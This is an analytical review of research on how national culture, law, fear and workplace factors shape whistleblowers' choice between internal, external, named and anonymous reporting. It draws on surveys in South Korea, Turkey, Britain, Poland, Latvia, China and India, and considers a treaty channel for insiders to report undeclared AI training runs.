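# How culture shapes the choice between internal, external and anonymous reporting, and what that means for an AI treaty channel

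## The choices open to a person who reports wrongdoing, and how a treaty changes them

Whistleblowing is reporting wrongdoing to someone who has the power to stop it. Most whistleblowers are insiders who know of a breach because they work on or near the project. Researchers have studied them for decades, mainly in companies and public offices. They have repeatedly asked why people in different countries seem to differ in whether they would report to a manager or a regulator, and whether they would give their name.

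The question also matters for any international agreement on artificial intelligence. A state that broke such an agreement would probably do so in secret, and its own engineers would be best placed to notice. Some AI governance researchers have therefore proposed channels for insiders to report breaches. These insiders would live in rival states, under different laws and perhaps with different ideas about loyalty.

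Suppose a group of states agrees to declare every large AI training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model. An international treaty body checks whether the states comply, and a national authority applies the agreement in each state. An engineer at a laboratory in one of these states is tracing a fault in a computing cluster when she finds a very large run that her state has not declared.

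### Whom to tell, and under what name

If the engineer decides to speak, she has to choose whom to tell. Internal reporting means telling someone within the organisation, such as a manager, the compliance office or a company hotline. External reporting means telling someone outside it, such as a regulator, a journalist, or a foreign or international body. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which sets minimum protection for whistleblowers in all member states, defines external reporting more narrowly, as reporting to an authority that a member state has designated for the purpose, and has separate rules for telling the public. Under the directive, states should encourage people to report internally first if the organisation can deal with the breach and the person reporting sees no risk of retaliation, but people may also go straight to the authority.

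She also has to decide whether to reveal her identity. In named reporting she gives her name openly. In confidential reporting the recipient knows who she is and promises not to tell anyone else. In anonymous reporting even the recipient does not know who she is. People often confuse the last two, but they can fail to protect her in different ways.

*Whistleblowing Management Systems and Speak-Up Cultures* (Vandekerckhove, 2026) sets out the limits of a promise of confidentiality. A court or an investigating authority may have the legal power to demand the reporter's name. Colleagues may guess it because the team is small or the investigator's questions point to one person. If the report is anonymous, the recipient doesn't know the name, but colleagues may still guess it. *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms*, a guide from the anti-corruption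 research centre U4, notes that the content of a message can identify its sender, whatever software carries it. For example, if twelve people could have seen the cluster's records, a report that describes those records narrows the search to those twelve.

Another drawback of an anonymous letter is that nobody can ask the writer what she meant. Two-way anonymous contact partly solves this. The engineer files her report through a secure web page and receives a code, which she later uses to read and answer questions from a recipient who still does not know her name. Or she can use an intermediary, such as a lawyer, who knows who she is and passes on the report without naming her.

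IZA World of Labor, which publishes research summaries for policymakers, points out that refusing anonymous reports makes reporting harder, and so should deter false reports along with some true ones. Vandekerckhove replies that a report, signed or not, is not evidence in itself but can lead to evidence. His point has some force for a treaty body with inspectors, since they need the engineer to give them a place and a date to check. But false reports are also a greater worry under a treaty than in a company, because a rival government has a motive to invent them.

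In *Cultural orientation and attitudes towards different forms of whistleblowing*, Park, Blenkinsopp and colleagues also distinguish formal reports, made through an established channel, from informal ones, made to somebody the reporter trusts. Combined with the choices between an internal and an external recipient and between giving a name and staying anonymous, this makes eight ways to blow the whistle. Surveys tend to ask about each choice separately. Park and colleagues did the same, and they acknowledge that this leaves open how the choices interact. For example, the engineer might be willing to sign a note to her manager but refuse to sign the same note to a foreign inspectorate.

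### What "internal" means under a treaty

Even in an ordinary company, it can be unclear whether a reporting channel is internal. Many firms pay a contractor to run their hotline, so the first person to hear the report is an outsider. Vandekerckhove classifies a channel by where the report ends up. By that test the hotline is internal, because the contractor passes the report to someone in the firm with a mandate to act on it.

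A treaty makes the problem worse because a report can now be internal or external to both the laboratory and the state. The engineer can report within the laboratory, to the national authority, or to the treaty body outside the country.

Reporting within the laboratory makes sense if the directors do not know about the run or if someone forgot to declare it, but it is of little use if the directors ordered the run and hid it.

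Employment lawyers would call a report to the national authority external, because it leaves the laboratory. For the treaty body, though, the report is still internal, because it has not left the state that made the promise. The authority has good reason to act if the laboratory deceived its own government, but if the government ordered the run, the engineer has reported the breach to the party responsible for it. In a state-run laboratory, there may be little difference between telling her employer and telling the authority. Confidentiality at this level is also exposed to political pressure. U4 notes that Donald Trump, during his first term as US president, demanded that a whistleblower from an intelligence agency be publicly named.

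Reporting to the treaty body sends the information out of the country. The government may regard this as handing secrets to rivals, some of whose citizens may work for the body, and may prosecute the engineer. It may do so even if it has joined the treaty, since a state can accept visits from inspectors without permitting its citizens to write to them. The report may also return to the engineer's country. If the treaty body forwards it to her national authority for comment, then by Vandekerckhove's test it has ended up inside the state.

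European law offers a rough comparison, because the EU also stands above its member states. Under the EU's whistleblower directive, people who report a breach directly to an EU body get the same protection as those who report to a national authority. But the directive does not affect member states' responsibility for national security or their laws on classified information. An undeclared training run, particularly one with military uses, could easily fall within those exceptions. So the nearest working model for reporting over a state's head does not extend to the kind of secret that an AI treaty body would most need to learn about.

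Workplace studies measure how people feel about reporting outside their organisation. Park and colleagues, for instance, define external whistleblowing as reporting to outside agencies that can correct the wrongdoing, and a respondent who reads such a question most likely pictures a domestic tax office or regulator. Willingness to report to these agencies may be a poor guide to willingness to report abroad. An engineer might report her employer to the national authority because she is loyal to her country, and avoid the treaty body for the same reason.

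### How researchers measure culture

The best-known measures of culture are country averages. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, compared answers to questionnaires across countries and gave each country a score, running roughly from 0 to 100, on several dimensions. *The 6D model of national culture*, a page on his own website, defines them briefly. The ones that matter most for whistleblowing are these:

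- Individualism is the extent to which people feel independent and expect to make their own choices.
- Collectivism is the opposite end of the same scale, where people feel that they belong to a larger whole and have a settled place in it.
- Power distance is the extent to which people with little power accept and expect that others have more.
- Uncertainty avoidance is anxiety and distrust in the face of the unknown, which is different from avoiding risk or following rules.

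Based on these definitions, people in a collectivist country might hesitate to expose a colleague, for the sake of harmony in the group. People used to steep hierarchies might hesitate to take a complaint to a superior, and so avoid internal channels. These predictions may not hold, and Hofstede's site describes the scores as rough "climate maps" that hide a good deal of variation within each country.

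The main danger is the ecological fallacy, the assumption that what is true of a group is true of its members. McSweeney (2013), in *Fashion founded on a flaw*, an attack on the use of Hofstede's scores, illustrates it with a classic result from the United States. Foreign-born people were slightly more likely to be illiterate (a correlation of 0.12), but states with larger foreign-born populations had less illiteracy (−0.53). Someone who had only the state figures could have wrongly concluded that foreign-born people were more likely to be literate.

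McSweeney also cites Hofstede's calculation that nationality accounted for only 4.2 per cent of the variation in individuals' answers. A later review of research on individualism put the figure at 1.2 per cent. Hofstede and his collaborators agree that the dimensions do not describe individuals, although McSweeney accuses them of forgetting this in practice. Questionnaires about values do not record behaviour, so in his view they cannot show that national culture causes anyone to act in a particular way.

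Country averages can still be useful despite this criticism. Even when differences between countries account for only a small share of the variation between individuals, two national averages can differ visibly, and someone planning a channel might reasonably want to know whether to expect many signed reports from one country and few from another. But the averages cannot predict what the engineer will do from her nationality.

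The alternative is to ask each respondent about their own values. This measures the person's cultural orientation, which is how far they lean towards individual or group goals and towards equality or hierarchy. Park and colleagues used a scheme that combines these two dimensions. Horizontal collectivists value common goals among equals, while vertical collectivists are loyal to the group and submit to its authorities. Horizontal individualists want to be self-reliant, and vertical individualists want to win. Respondents rate statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

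Such questionnaires are fairly imprecise. Park and colleagues started with 24 statements and had to discard 14 because the answers did not fit the four types well enough. But questionnaires let researchers separate a person's values from the person's country. *The influence of country of origin and espoused national culture on whistleblowing*, which draws on 432 accounting students from two countries, treats country of origin and each student's own values as distinct factors. If country still matters after accounting for values, either something else about the country affects reporting or the questionnaire did not measure part of the culture.

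People surveyed in different cultures may also not be answering the same question. Vandekerckhove, Uys and colleagues observe in *Understandings of whistleblowing* that the term "whistleblowing" comes from particular societies, and they doubt that researchers can study it in the same way everywhere. In a translated questionnaire, the word used may mean doing the public a service in one language and informing on colleagues in another.

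### Explanations that compete with culture

If a survey found that engineers in one country were more willing than engineers in another to sign a report to a regulator, different values could explain the gap, but so could other factors. Pillay (2015) lists cultural reluctance as one of several barriers that may shape an employee's intentions, along with personal ethics, fear of retaliation and confidence in the organisation's system.

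One country's law may protect people who go directly to a regulator, while another's protects only those who tried their employer first. Even within the European Union, the whistleblower directive leaves each state to decide whether companies and authorities must accept and follow up anonymous reports. A person who reports internally under her own name may therefore be following the law rather than a cultural preference.

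The expected punishment may also differ. IZA World of Labor lists ostracism by colleagues, harassment, a blocked career, dismissal and the fear that other employers will hear of it. How much these threats matter depends on things unrelated to values, such as how easily a dismissed employee can find other work. An engineer has more to lose from a quarrel with an AI laboratory in a country with two such laboratories than in one with fifty.

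The choice also depends on trust in the recipient. People may avoid a regulator because it leaks names or has never been known to act. U4 describes how staff learn that reporting is futile and risky when an office does not respond. Some people use a channel only because it is the one they have. The European directive generally requires companies with 50 or more workers to set up an internal channel, so an employee of a smaller firm may have no internal hotline to choose.

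These explanations overlap. Voters' values shape laws, and people who have lived for a long time under a harsh law may come to describe silence as loyalty. The explanations are still worth trying to separate because they call for different remedies. An engineer who stays silent out of fear might use an anonymous channel. One who thinks it is wrong to report her country would not use it, however well it hid her name, and one who has never heard of a channel only needs to be told about it.

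The most informative comparisons hold some of the possible explanations constant, which a comparison of two national averages does not. Researchers can compare people with different values under the same law, one country before and after a change in the law, or offices of one multinational company that share a hotline.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of the evidence on reporting concerns stated preferences, meaning what people say they would do or approve of. According to IZA World of Labor, about 60 per cent of empirical studies of internal whistleblowing ask people about their intentions in invented situations. Such surveys are cheap, and researchers can use them to present the same situation to people in many countries. But they are prone to "hypothetical bias", the gap between what people say they would do and what they do. Respondents may also give the answer that sounds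 respectable, and what sounds respectable may vary between countries. Some surveys ask only about approval. Park and colleagues asked students whether they approved of another person's report, and note that they never asked what the students would do themselves.

In a scenario experiment, researchers give different versions of a story to randomly chosen groups. If only one group reads that the company has an anonymous hotline, a difference in their answers is very likely due to the hotline. This is better evidence of cause than an ordinary survey, but participants still only say what they would do. Laboratory experiments, about a fifth of the studies by IZA's count, attach real money to the decision, but losing a few euros is far less serious than losing a career, let alone being tried for treason.

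Laws show which routes a state permits and whom it promises to protect. They do not show whether anybody believes the promise.

Usage records, such as the number of calls to a company hotline and the share of callers who gave a name, come closest to observed behaviour, but they leave out everyone who saw wrongdoing and said nothing. If a country sends few reports, its employees may be timid, there may be little wrongdoing, or people may not have heard of the hotline, and it is impossible to tell which from the count alone. The share of anonymous reports is somewhat easier to interpret because it compares people who all decided to speak, but it also depends on what the law and the hotline allow. No such records exist for the engineer's situation, because there is not yet an AI treaty body to receive her report.

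## Students in South Korea, Turkey and Britain: a survey of preferred channels

In 2006 Park and colleagues surveyed 759 social science undergraduates: 284 in South Korea, 230 in Turkey and 245 in Britain. The survey covers both of the engineer's choices, whom to tell and whether to give their name. It also measures each student's values, so we can compare the influence of those values with that of the student's country. On Hofstede's scale, South Korea is highly collectivist, Britain is highly individualist, and Turkey is somewhere in between.

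### The questions

All the students read the same short story, in which a man who has worked for a company for five years discovers by chance that its sales department has evaded tax by falsifying accounts and receipts. The students then rated 14 ways he might report it, from 1 (strongly disapprove) to 5 (strongly approve). The researchers averaged these ratings into scores for six forms of reporting: internal and external, named and anonymous, and formal and informal. Anonymous reports included those made under an assumed name, and informal reports still went to somebody able to correct the problem.

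Some of these categories are broad. External reporting covered telling the authorities, another outside agency or the public, so a student who approved of the man going to the tax office but not to the newspapers would give it a middling score. The survey also had no question about confidential reporting, so a student who thought that only the recipient should know the man's name could not say so.

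The students could approve of both forms in each pair, or of neither. Approval of internal reporting was almost unrelated to approval of external reporting (a correlation of 0.04), but students who approved of named reporting tended to disapprove of anonymous reporting (−0.41).

The researchers kept ten statements to measure the four cultural orientations. Horizontal individualists agreed that they would rather depend on themselves than on others, and vertical individualists agreed that it annoys them when other people perform better. Horizontal collectivists agreed that their happiness depends on the happiness of those around them. The three statements for vertical collectivism were all about family, such as a duty to care for relatives even when that means sacrificing one's own wishes, and none mentioned an employer or a country. Someone can be devoted to their parents and feel no loyalty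 to their employer, so this scale is a weak guide to loyalty at work and an even weaker one to loyalty to a state.

### A shared preference for internal reporting

The table gives the average approval in each country.

| Form of reporting | South Korea | Turkey | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 3.49 | 3.69 | 3.97 |
| External | 2.53 | 2.85 | 2.38 |
| Named | 2.66 | 2.94 | 2.87 |
| Anonymous | 3.23 | 2.98 | 2.99 |
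| Formal | 3.64 | 3.40 | 3.91 |
| Informal | 3.50 | 3.33 | 3.31 |

In every country, the average was higher for internal than for external reporting, higher for anonymous than for named, and higher for formal than for informal. Park and colleagues describe this as a consistent pattern of preference. But they tested whether the countries differed, not whether the gaps within each country were larger than chance would produce, and some of those gaps are tiny.

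Students in all three countries clearly preferred internal to external reporting, by 0.96 points in South Korea, 0.84 in Turkey and 1.59 in Britain. Only the South Koreans clearly preferred anonymity, by 0.57 points. The gaps in Britain (0.12) and Turkey (0.04) could easily be chance, because individual answers varied so widely. Only the British clearly preferred formal reporting through official procedures, by 0.60 points. The gaps in South Korea (0.14) and Turkey (0.07) could also be chance.

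External reporting scored below 3, the midpoint of the scale, in all three countries. So did named reporting, which means that students on balance mildly disapproved of a man who gave his name. Anonymous reporting averaged almost exactly 3 in Turkey and Britain and only slightly more in South Korea, so students were not enthusiastic about it either.

Park and colleagues suggest that an anonymous channel would be particularly effective in South Korea. Their guess is reasonable, but it rests on a half-point difference in how students rated somebody else's conduct. The survey also cannot show whether the South Korean students leaned towards anonymity because of their values or because of what they knew about South Korean law and how employers there treat people who report under their own names.

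### How much nationality and values explain

The published test results imply that nationality accounted for about 5.5 per cent of the variation in students' approval of internal reporting, about 4.5 per cent for external reporting and only 1.3 per cent for anonymous reporting. Two students from the same country could easily disagree more than the average South Korean disagreed with the average Briton.

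Even these small shares may partly reflect age rather than nationality. The South Korean sample included 62 students aged 25 to 29, while the Turkish sample had two and the British none. Nearly six in ten of the British students were under 20, compared with 8 of the 284 South Koreans. Students who have had a few years to think about jobs may answer differently from those who have just left school.

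Park and colleagues then estimated, separately for each country, how well the four cultural orientations together predicted students' answers. The orientations best predicted British students' approval of formal reporting, explaining 13 per cent of the variation. They explained about 10 per cent of the variation in Turkish students' approval of internal reporting. They never explained much more than 2 per cent of the variation in South Korean students' answers about any type of reporting, or in answers about external reporting in any of the three countries.

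The researchers conclude that nationality had a much greater effect than cultural orientation. Their figures support this for external reporting but not for anonymous reporting, where cultural orientation explained about 6 per cent of the variation among Turkish students and 3 per cent among British ones, more than nationality explained across the whole sample. The two calculations are not strictly comparable, but both leave most of the variation between students unexplained.

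The same value could have opposite effects in different countries, which is a more serious problem for predicting behaviour from values. Self-reliant students (horizontal individualists) approved less of named reporting in Britain and more of it in Turkey. Students who valued common goals among equals (horizontal collectivists) approved more of external reporting in South Korea and less of it in Turkey. Of the 72 relationships the researchers examined, 21 were statistically significant, and most of those were weak. The treaty body therefore could not tell from the engineer's self-reliance whether she is more or less likely to sign her report.

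The strongest relationship was among Turkish students, where those with a stronger sense of family duty approved more of anonymous reporting (coefficient 0.44). This may have little to do with collectivism as Hofstede meant it, because someone whose relatives depend on their salary has a practical reason to report anonymously in any culture.

### The predictions about collectivism

Some of the South Korean answers fit the predictions that collectivists disapprove of whistleblowing and that people used to hierarchy avoid internal channels. The South Korean students approved of internal reporting less than the Turkish and British students did, and they approved of anonymous reporting more.

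Other answers do not fit the idea that collectivists dislike exposing their group to outsiders. British students approved least of external reporting, with an average of 2.38 against 2.53 in South Korea, where the idea would imply the lowest score. Turkish students, who should have come out in the middle, approved most of external reporting and least of formal reporting.

The students' own values did not match their countries' reputations very well either. On horizontal collectivism, the South Koreans averaged 3.73, the British 3.64 and the Turks 3.42. On vertical collectivism, all three groups were within 0.17 points of each other. The South Koreans stood out for vertical individualism, the wish to do better than other people, averaging 3.68 compared with 2.97 in Britain and 2.85 in Turkey. Since they did not express unusually strong collectivism, it is hard to attribute their answers about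 reporting channels to it.

Poland and Latvia provide another test because their Hofstede scores differ a good deal. Poland scores 68 on power distance and 47 on individualism, while Latvia scores 44 and 70. Both differences suggest that Poles should be less favourable to whistleblowing. However, some research links competitive, assertive cultures with more willingness to report, and Poland scores far higher than Latvia on that dimension. Both countries belong to the European Union and apply its whistleblower directive, so their laws are more alike than those of South Korea, Turkey and Britain.

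In *The Role of National Culture in Shaping Perceptions of Internal Whistleblowing*, Świątek-Barylska and Braila (2024) gave three workplace scenarios to 97 professionals in Poland and 63 in Latvia. On a five-point measure of how favourably people saw internal reporting, the median was 4.5 in Poland and 4.42 in Latvia. About a quarter of the Polish respondents were in the most favourable band, compared with fewer than a tenth of the Latvians, the reverse of what one would predict from power distance and individualism. Respondents' preferred channel depended on the scenario rather than their nationality. They were more favourable to reporting when the wrongdoing could cause a building to collapse, or when reporting was part of the person's job, than when the wrongdoing posed little danger to society.

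Świątek-Barylska and Braila conclude that national culture matters less than they had assumed. Their evidence is fairly thin, because they used a convenience sample of 63, which is too small to rule out a moderate difference. They also suggest that decades of Soviet domination may have left Poles and Latvians with a similar attitude to reporting that Hofstede's dimensions do not capture. If so, culture does matter, but the usual scores are the wrong way to measure it. Either way, a treaty body that used those scores to choose a channel for each country would have expected a difference between Poland and Latvia that the researchers did not find.

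### Differences within one country

Researchers have studied Turkey several times, which makes it the best place to compare differences between countries with differences within one. Nayır and Herzig (2012), in *Value Orientations as Determinants of Preference for External and Anonymous Whistleblowing*, found that people's values were related to the form of reporting they preferred. The main pattern, described in *Influence of Ethical Position on Whistleblowing Behaviour* (Nayır, Rehg and Asa, 2016), is that potential whistleblowers in private companies were reluctant to go outside the organisation, and those who intended to report wanted as much anonymity as possible.

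Nayır and colleagues later compared 327 managers in private companies with 405 officials in public institutions, using questions from the survey of students reworded to ask what respondents would do themselves. Officials were less willing than managers to report externally (an average of 2.00 against 2.38), anonymously (2.16 against 2.61) or internally (3.41 against 3.63). Their greater reluctance to report externally was therefore not simply a preference for internal channels.

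The next table compares this difference within Turkey with the differences among students in the three countries. The percentages are rough estimates from the published test results.

| Form of reporting | Variation explained by nationality (students) | Variation explained by sector (Turkish employees) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | 5.5% | 1.6% |
| External | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| Anonymous | 1.3% | 4.5% |

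Answers about anonymous reporting differed more between Turkish state and company employees than among South Korean, Turkish and British students. For external reporting the two differences were about equal, and only for internal reporting was the difference between nationalities clearly larger. The comparison is imperfect because the students judged another person's conduct while the employees predicted their own. Still, it gives no reason to assume that an insider's country predicts her choice of channel better than the type of organisation she works for does.

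Law probably explains part of the gap between officials and managers. Nayır and colleagues point out that a Turkish statute of 1965 bars public employees from speaking to the media without permission. The ban continues after they leave office, unless the minister gives written consent, and officials who break it can face sanctions. But the ban does not explain why officials were also more reluctant to report internally. The officials were older, more often male, and had been in their jobs almost twice as long on average (12.5 years against 6.8), and any of these differences could have affected their answers.

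Personal ethics explain another part. The officials scored higher on idealism, which here means the belief that one can always do right without harming anyone. Idealistic employees in both sectors were more willing to report internally and less willing to report externally or anonymously. But officials remained more reluctant to use all three channels after the researchers accounted for these beliefs.

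The Turkish employees' answers also help show whether people connect whom they report to with whether they give their name, which the survey of students left open. Employees who were willing to report externally tended to be willing to report anonymously too (a correlation of 0.55), while willingness to report internally was almost unrelated to anonymity (0.07). Nayır and colleagues suggest that external and anonymous reporting form a single option in Turkey. Among the students in three countries the corresponding correlation was only 0.14, perhaps because they were not imagining the risk to themselves. If the engineer thinks as the Turkish employees did, she may be content to give her name to her manager but expect a foreign inspectorate to let her withhold it.

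Workplace culture may matter as well. *Organizational Culture and Intentions Towards Types of Whistleblowing* (2017), which draws on 274 employees in Ethiopia and 254 in Turkey, links a hierarchical organisational culture with greater willingness to report externally and anonymously. This resembles the old prediction that hierarchy drives people away from internal channels, but it concerns the employer's hierarchy rather than the nation's. Two AI laboratories in the same city could differ in this respect as much as two countries do.

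### Whose approval counts

Values and nationality leave most of the variation unexplained, so other factors may help predict who is willing to report externally. For *Whistleblowing as Planned Behavior*, Park and Blenkinsopp (2009) surveyed 296 South Korean police officers in 2003 and 2004, asking how hard each would try to report workplace wrongdoing, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very hard). The average was 3.01 for internal reporting and 2.13 for external reporting.

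The researchers tested three possible predictors, taken from a general psychological theory of how people form intentions. The first was the officer's attitude, meaning whether he or she expected reporting to do good, for example by controlling corruption. The second was perceived social approval, which combined how proud family, colleagues, supervisor, friends and neighbours would be and how much the officer cared what they thought. The third was perceived control, meaning whether the officer expected the organisation to obstruct the report, ignore it or retaliate.

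All three predictors were significant for internal reporting, and together they explained about 25 per cent of the variation. For external reporting they explained about 11 per cent, and only perceived social approval was statistically significant. The effect of approval was almost the same size for both kinds of reporting, but the other two predictors had much weaker effects on external reporting. Park and Blenkinsopp suggest that external reporters already know that the organisation will be hostile, so the question becomes whether they can survive the decision, which depends a great deal on other people's support.

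The officers expected more support from family and friends than from people at work. On a five-point scale of how proud each group would be, they rated their families 3.07, their friends 3.00, their colleagues 2.46 and their immediate supervisors 2.32.

Park and Blenkinsopp mention other researchers' suggestion that social approval may matter more in collectivist societies, but they surveyed only one country and could not test it. The result may also reflect police work, which demands hierarchy and loyalty to a team almost everywhere. For a treaty channel, the result raises the possibility that hiding the engineer's name would not be enough. If she believes her family and friends would regard her as a traitor, she may decide against reporting even if none of them would ever find out.

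### Students, invented cases and translated questions

One objection to the original survey is that undergraduates have little experience of employers and nothing to lose by approving of a fictional man's honesty. Later studies partly answer this. Turkish employees ranked the options in the same order as Turkish students, with internal reporting first, then anonymous, then external. South Korean police officers also preferred internal to external reporting. Nayır and colleagues cite a comparison of students in Iran and Turkey in which both groups tended towards internal reporting, though the Iranians preferred to report informally and the Turks formally. The preference for internal reporting is therefore not limited to one sample of students.

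The strength of these preferences is less certain. Turkish students gave external reporting an average of 2.85, while Turkish employees gave it 2.17. That drop of 0.68 points is larger than any gap between countries in the student survey. The employees had real jobs and were also describing their own intentions, so we can't tell which of these differences caused the drop. But the student averages probably overstate how many people would report externally.

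The choice of case is another weakness, because tax evasion in a sales department is a fairly ordinary offence with no immediate victim. People might choose differently if lives were at stake. The Turkish employees and the police officers answered about wrongdoing in general, and their order of preference was similar, but the Polish and Latvian professionals changed their preferred channel from one scenario to the next. None of these studies described a breach of an international agreement or a foreign recipient, so the results cannot show how the engineer would see either.

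Translation is a harder problem. Park and colleagues wrote their questionnaire in English, so the South Korean and Turkish students presumably answered a translation, and some phrases may have changed meaning. People in some countries may also be more likely than others to choose the ends of a scale. This problem largely doesn't affect the gap between Turkish officials and managers, because both groups lived in the same country and answered the same questions. It does affect the Polish and Latvian study, whose questionnaire was available in Polish, Russian and English but not in Latvian, so many of the Latvian respondents may have answered in a second language.

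No study in this group addresses the objection that people may not do what they say. Park and Blenkinsopp argue that intentions predict behaviour better than attitudes do, which is a reason to prefer the surveys of employees and police officers to the survey of students. But they accept that intentions are only a substitute for behaviour. Park and colleagues proposed a better test, comparing how often people report, and by which route, at one multinational company's sites in different countries.

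## Employees in China and India: when they would report outside the company

Oelrich and Erlebach (2021), in *Taking it outside*, analysed a telephone survey of 942 employees of private companies, 475 in China and 467 in India. About a third of them had at some point suspected serious fraud or corruption at their current workplace.

### A telephone survey of 942 employees

A polling firm called randomly generated phone numbers and interviewed people in their own language for about 20 minutes. Respondents had to be at least 21, hold a degree or equivalent, and work for a private company with at least 100 employees. The sample therefore represents graduates in medium-sized and large companies, many of them managers, although Oelrich and Erlebach call it "quasi-representative". The interviewers said that a German university was running the study and promised anonymity. Some people may still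 have given safe answers because a stranger was asking them about corruption on behalf of a foreign institution.

The two groups differed in much more than nationality:

| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 56% | 20% |
| Employer has 250 staff or fewer | 38% | 13% |
| Employer has 1,000 staff or more | 14% | 40% |
| Employer is listed on a stock exchange | 19% | 81% |

Respondents who had suspected a crime said whether they had reported it. The others considered a hypothetical case of corruption in their company, in which they could not talk to their supervisor or colleagues, and rated how likely they would be to report it. About half of all respondents had reported a crime or said they probably would, and a third had not or said they probably would not.

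Indian respondents averaged 3.46 and Chinese respondents 3.00, with a real report scored as 5 and a real silence as 1. The gap was significant among people describing something that had really happened to them but not in responses to the invented case, so a survey of intentions alone would have missed it.

### The channels they named

The survey covered four channels. Three were internal: an "internal ombudsperson" (a person inside the company, such as a compliance officer), a telephone hotline, and a web page or intranet form. The fourth was an external agency, which could be a regulator, another authority or an outside ombudsperson. This category mixes external and internal channels, because an outside ombudsperson who passes reports back to management counts as internal by Vandekerckhove's test.

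To compare preferences fairly, Oelrich and Erlebach kept only the 451 people who knew of all four channels and had not ruled out reporting. They did not publish the share of employees who chose each channel, but the order can be inferred from their statistical tests. In China, the compliance officer came first, followed by the web page, the hotline and the external agency. The only significant differences were between the agency and the top two channels. In India, the compliance officer came first by a wide margin, and the external agency came second, significantly ahead of both the hotline and the web page.

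Oelrich and Erlebach conclude that employees in China and India prefer internal channels. This is only partly true for India, where people preferred a compliance officer to an outside agency but preferred an outside agency to their company's own hotline.

Indians were also more likely than Chinese respondents to name the external agency and to name the compliance officer; respondents could evidently name more than one channel. The published figures imply that about 55 per cent of the 451 named the external agency, including roughly two-thirds of the Indians and two-fifths of the Chinese. These estimates cover people who were already open to reporting, but they fit poorly with the researchers' description of external channels as a "last resort".

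Fewer Chinese respondents named the compliance officer, and Oelrich and Erlebach suggest two possible reasons. Chinese employees may use web-based systems more, though the study's own test found almost no difference between the countries on that channel. They may also trust a compliance officer less because the officer learns who they are. This second explanation is plausible, but the survey did not ask people whether they would give their name.

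### Fear, company size and gender

Oelrich and Erlebach then compared people who chose the external agency with those who kept to internal channels. Employees were more likely to go outside if they had more fear of retaliation, worked for a smaller company, or had worked longer for their company. Age and seniority made no significant difference. Company size may matter because smaller companies have weaker internal systems, or because it is easier to guess who sent a report when few people could have known.

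Women were more likely than men to choose the external agency in one of the two statistical models but not in the other. Fear mattered mainly for men, and in the first model its effect among women was close to zero. This difference was statistically significant only because the researchers tested for an effect in one direction. Oelrich and Erlebach think that women may expect retaliation whichever channel they use, so that extra fear changes their choice less.

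The result about fear is hard to interpret. The researchers averaged three worries: disadvantages at work, loss of confidentiality or anonymity, and a careless investigation, which is closer to distrust than to fear. The wording of the question is a bigger problem. Interviewers asked what concerns people had about reporting "in this way", apparently meaning by the route they had chosen. If so, people who chose an outside agency may have expressed more fear because they found that route more frightening, not because fear led them to choose it.

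Other studies agree that fear matters but disagree on how. *The effects of retaliation on whistleblowing intentions in China banking industry* (2020) surveyed 471 employees at nine Chinese organisations and compared fear with ethical outlook, professional identity and trust in a supervisor. Fear was the strongest predictor of external reporting but not of internal reporting. All 471 worked in the same industry and country, so nationality cannot explain the variation among them. Among the South Korean police officers, however, expecting obstruction or retaliation did not significantly predict external reporting.

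Whether an employee was Chinese or Indian no longer made a significant difference once Oelrich and Erlebach accounted for fear, company size and the other factors. Some of these factors, rather than culture, might therefore explain the gap between the two countries. Fear is a better candidate than company size, because the Indians reported more of it. Company size cannot explain the gap, because the Indians worked for larger companies, which should have made them less likely to report outside the company.

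Missing data may also have hidden a real difference between the countries. The published statistics imply that the model ran on only about 280 of the 451 people, probably because the survey recorded a job position for fewer than half of the Indian respondents.

### What the law requires of the employer

Oelrich and Erlebach's comparison of the two countries' laws suggests another explanation for the gap. China's 2008 rules on internal controls, nicknamed "China-SOX" after the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act, require companies listed on a domestic stock exchange to set up a whistleblowing system but only encourage other companies to do so. India's Companies Act of 2013 and the rules under it impose a similar duty on listed companies, companies that take deposits from the public, and companies that have borrowed more than 500 million rupees (about $7 million) from banks and public lenders.

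Four in five Indian respondents worked for listed companies, compared with one in five Chinese respondents. So most of the Indians worked for employers legally required to provide an internal channel, and most of the Chinese probably did not. If Indians are more inclined to approach a compliance officer, the reason may be that the law has given them one, rather than their beliefs about loyalty or hierarchy. Indian companies did have more channels than Chinese ones, but the difference disappeared among the largest companies.

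The researchers kept only people who knew of all four channels, so they excluded employees who did not choose a channel because they did not have it. But two companies can both have a compliance officer and differ in whether anybody trusts her. A company that must satisfy a stock exchange may give her more staff and independence than a company that appointed her voluntarily. The statistical models did not include whether the employer was listed, so they cannot separate the effect of listing from that of nationality. Comparing listed and unlisted companies within China would tell us more about the law than comparing China with India.

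The two countries also differ in how they protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Under Chinese labour law, an employer who punishes a whistleblower may face a fine or criminal sanctions, and a court can order the company to take back a dismissed employee or pay compensation. Indian company law requires protection against victimisation but leaves each company to decide what that means. Oelrich and Erlebach consider the Chinese protections more comprehensive, but also scattered across many laws and harder to follow.

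The law does not fully explain the difference either. Chinese authorities pay rewards for tips about tax, food and medicines, which should draw Chinese employees towards external reporting, yet Indian employees named the external agency more often. The rewards may not apply to most of the fraud that office workers see, or the Indian employees may have meant an outside ombudsperson when they named an external agency.

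### Signed and unsigned reports to the authorities

Laws also affect whether people give their names, and neither country applies one rule to all reports. According to Oelrich and Erlebach, China's rules for listed companies provide for anonymous reporting. But the discipline bodies of the Communist Party of China, which investigate Party members and people who exercise public power, prefer signed reports.

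China's discipline inspection and supervision bodies handle reports under the General Office of the CPC Central Committee's *纪检监察机关处理检举控告工作规则* (2020), or working rules for handling reports and accusations. A signed report must give the sender's real name and contact details. The discipline body deals with signed reports first and tells the sender within 15 working days whether it has accepted the case. It must also tell the sender the outcome within 15 working days of finishing the case. It may pay a reward if the report helps to solve a major case or recover large losses.

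The same bodies must accept an unsigned report if it falls within their remit, and they treat a report under a false name as unsigned. Staff may not examine the handwriting or trace the internet address on their own initiative, but they may do so if they suspect a malicious false accusation and a commission at city level or above approves. An anonymous reporter therefore has some protection, but the authorities decide when to lift it. The rules also do not guarantee her priority, a reply or a reward.

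In what Chinese officials call real-name reporting, the sender signs the report, but staff must keep the sender's name, workplace and allegations secret, including from the accused. This makes it closer to confidential reporting than to open, named reporting. It does involve personal contact, however. At the Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine, for example, the discipline office telephones or interviews the sender of a signed letter to check that the name is real.

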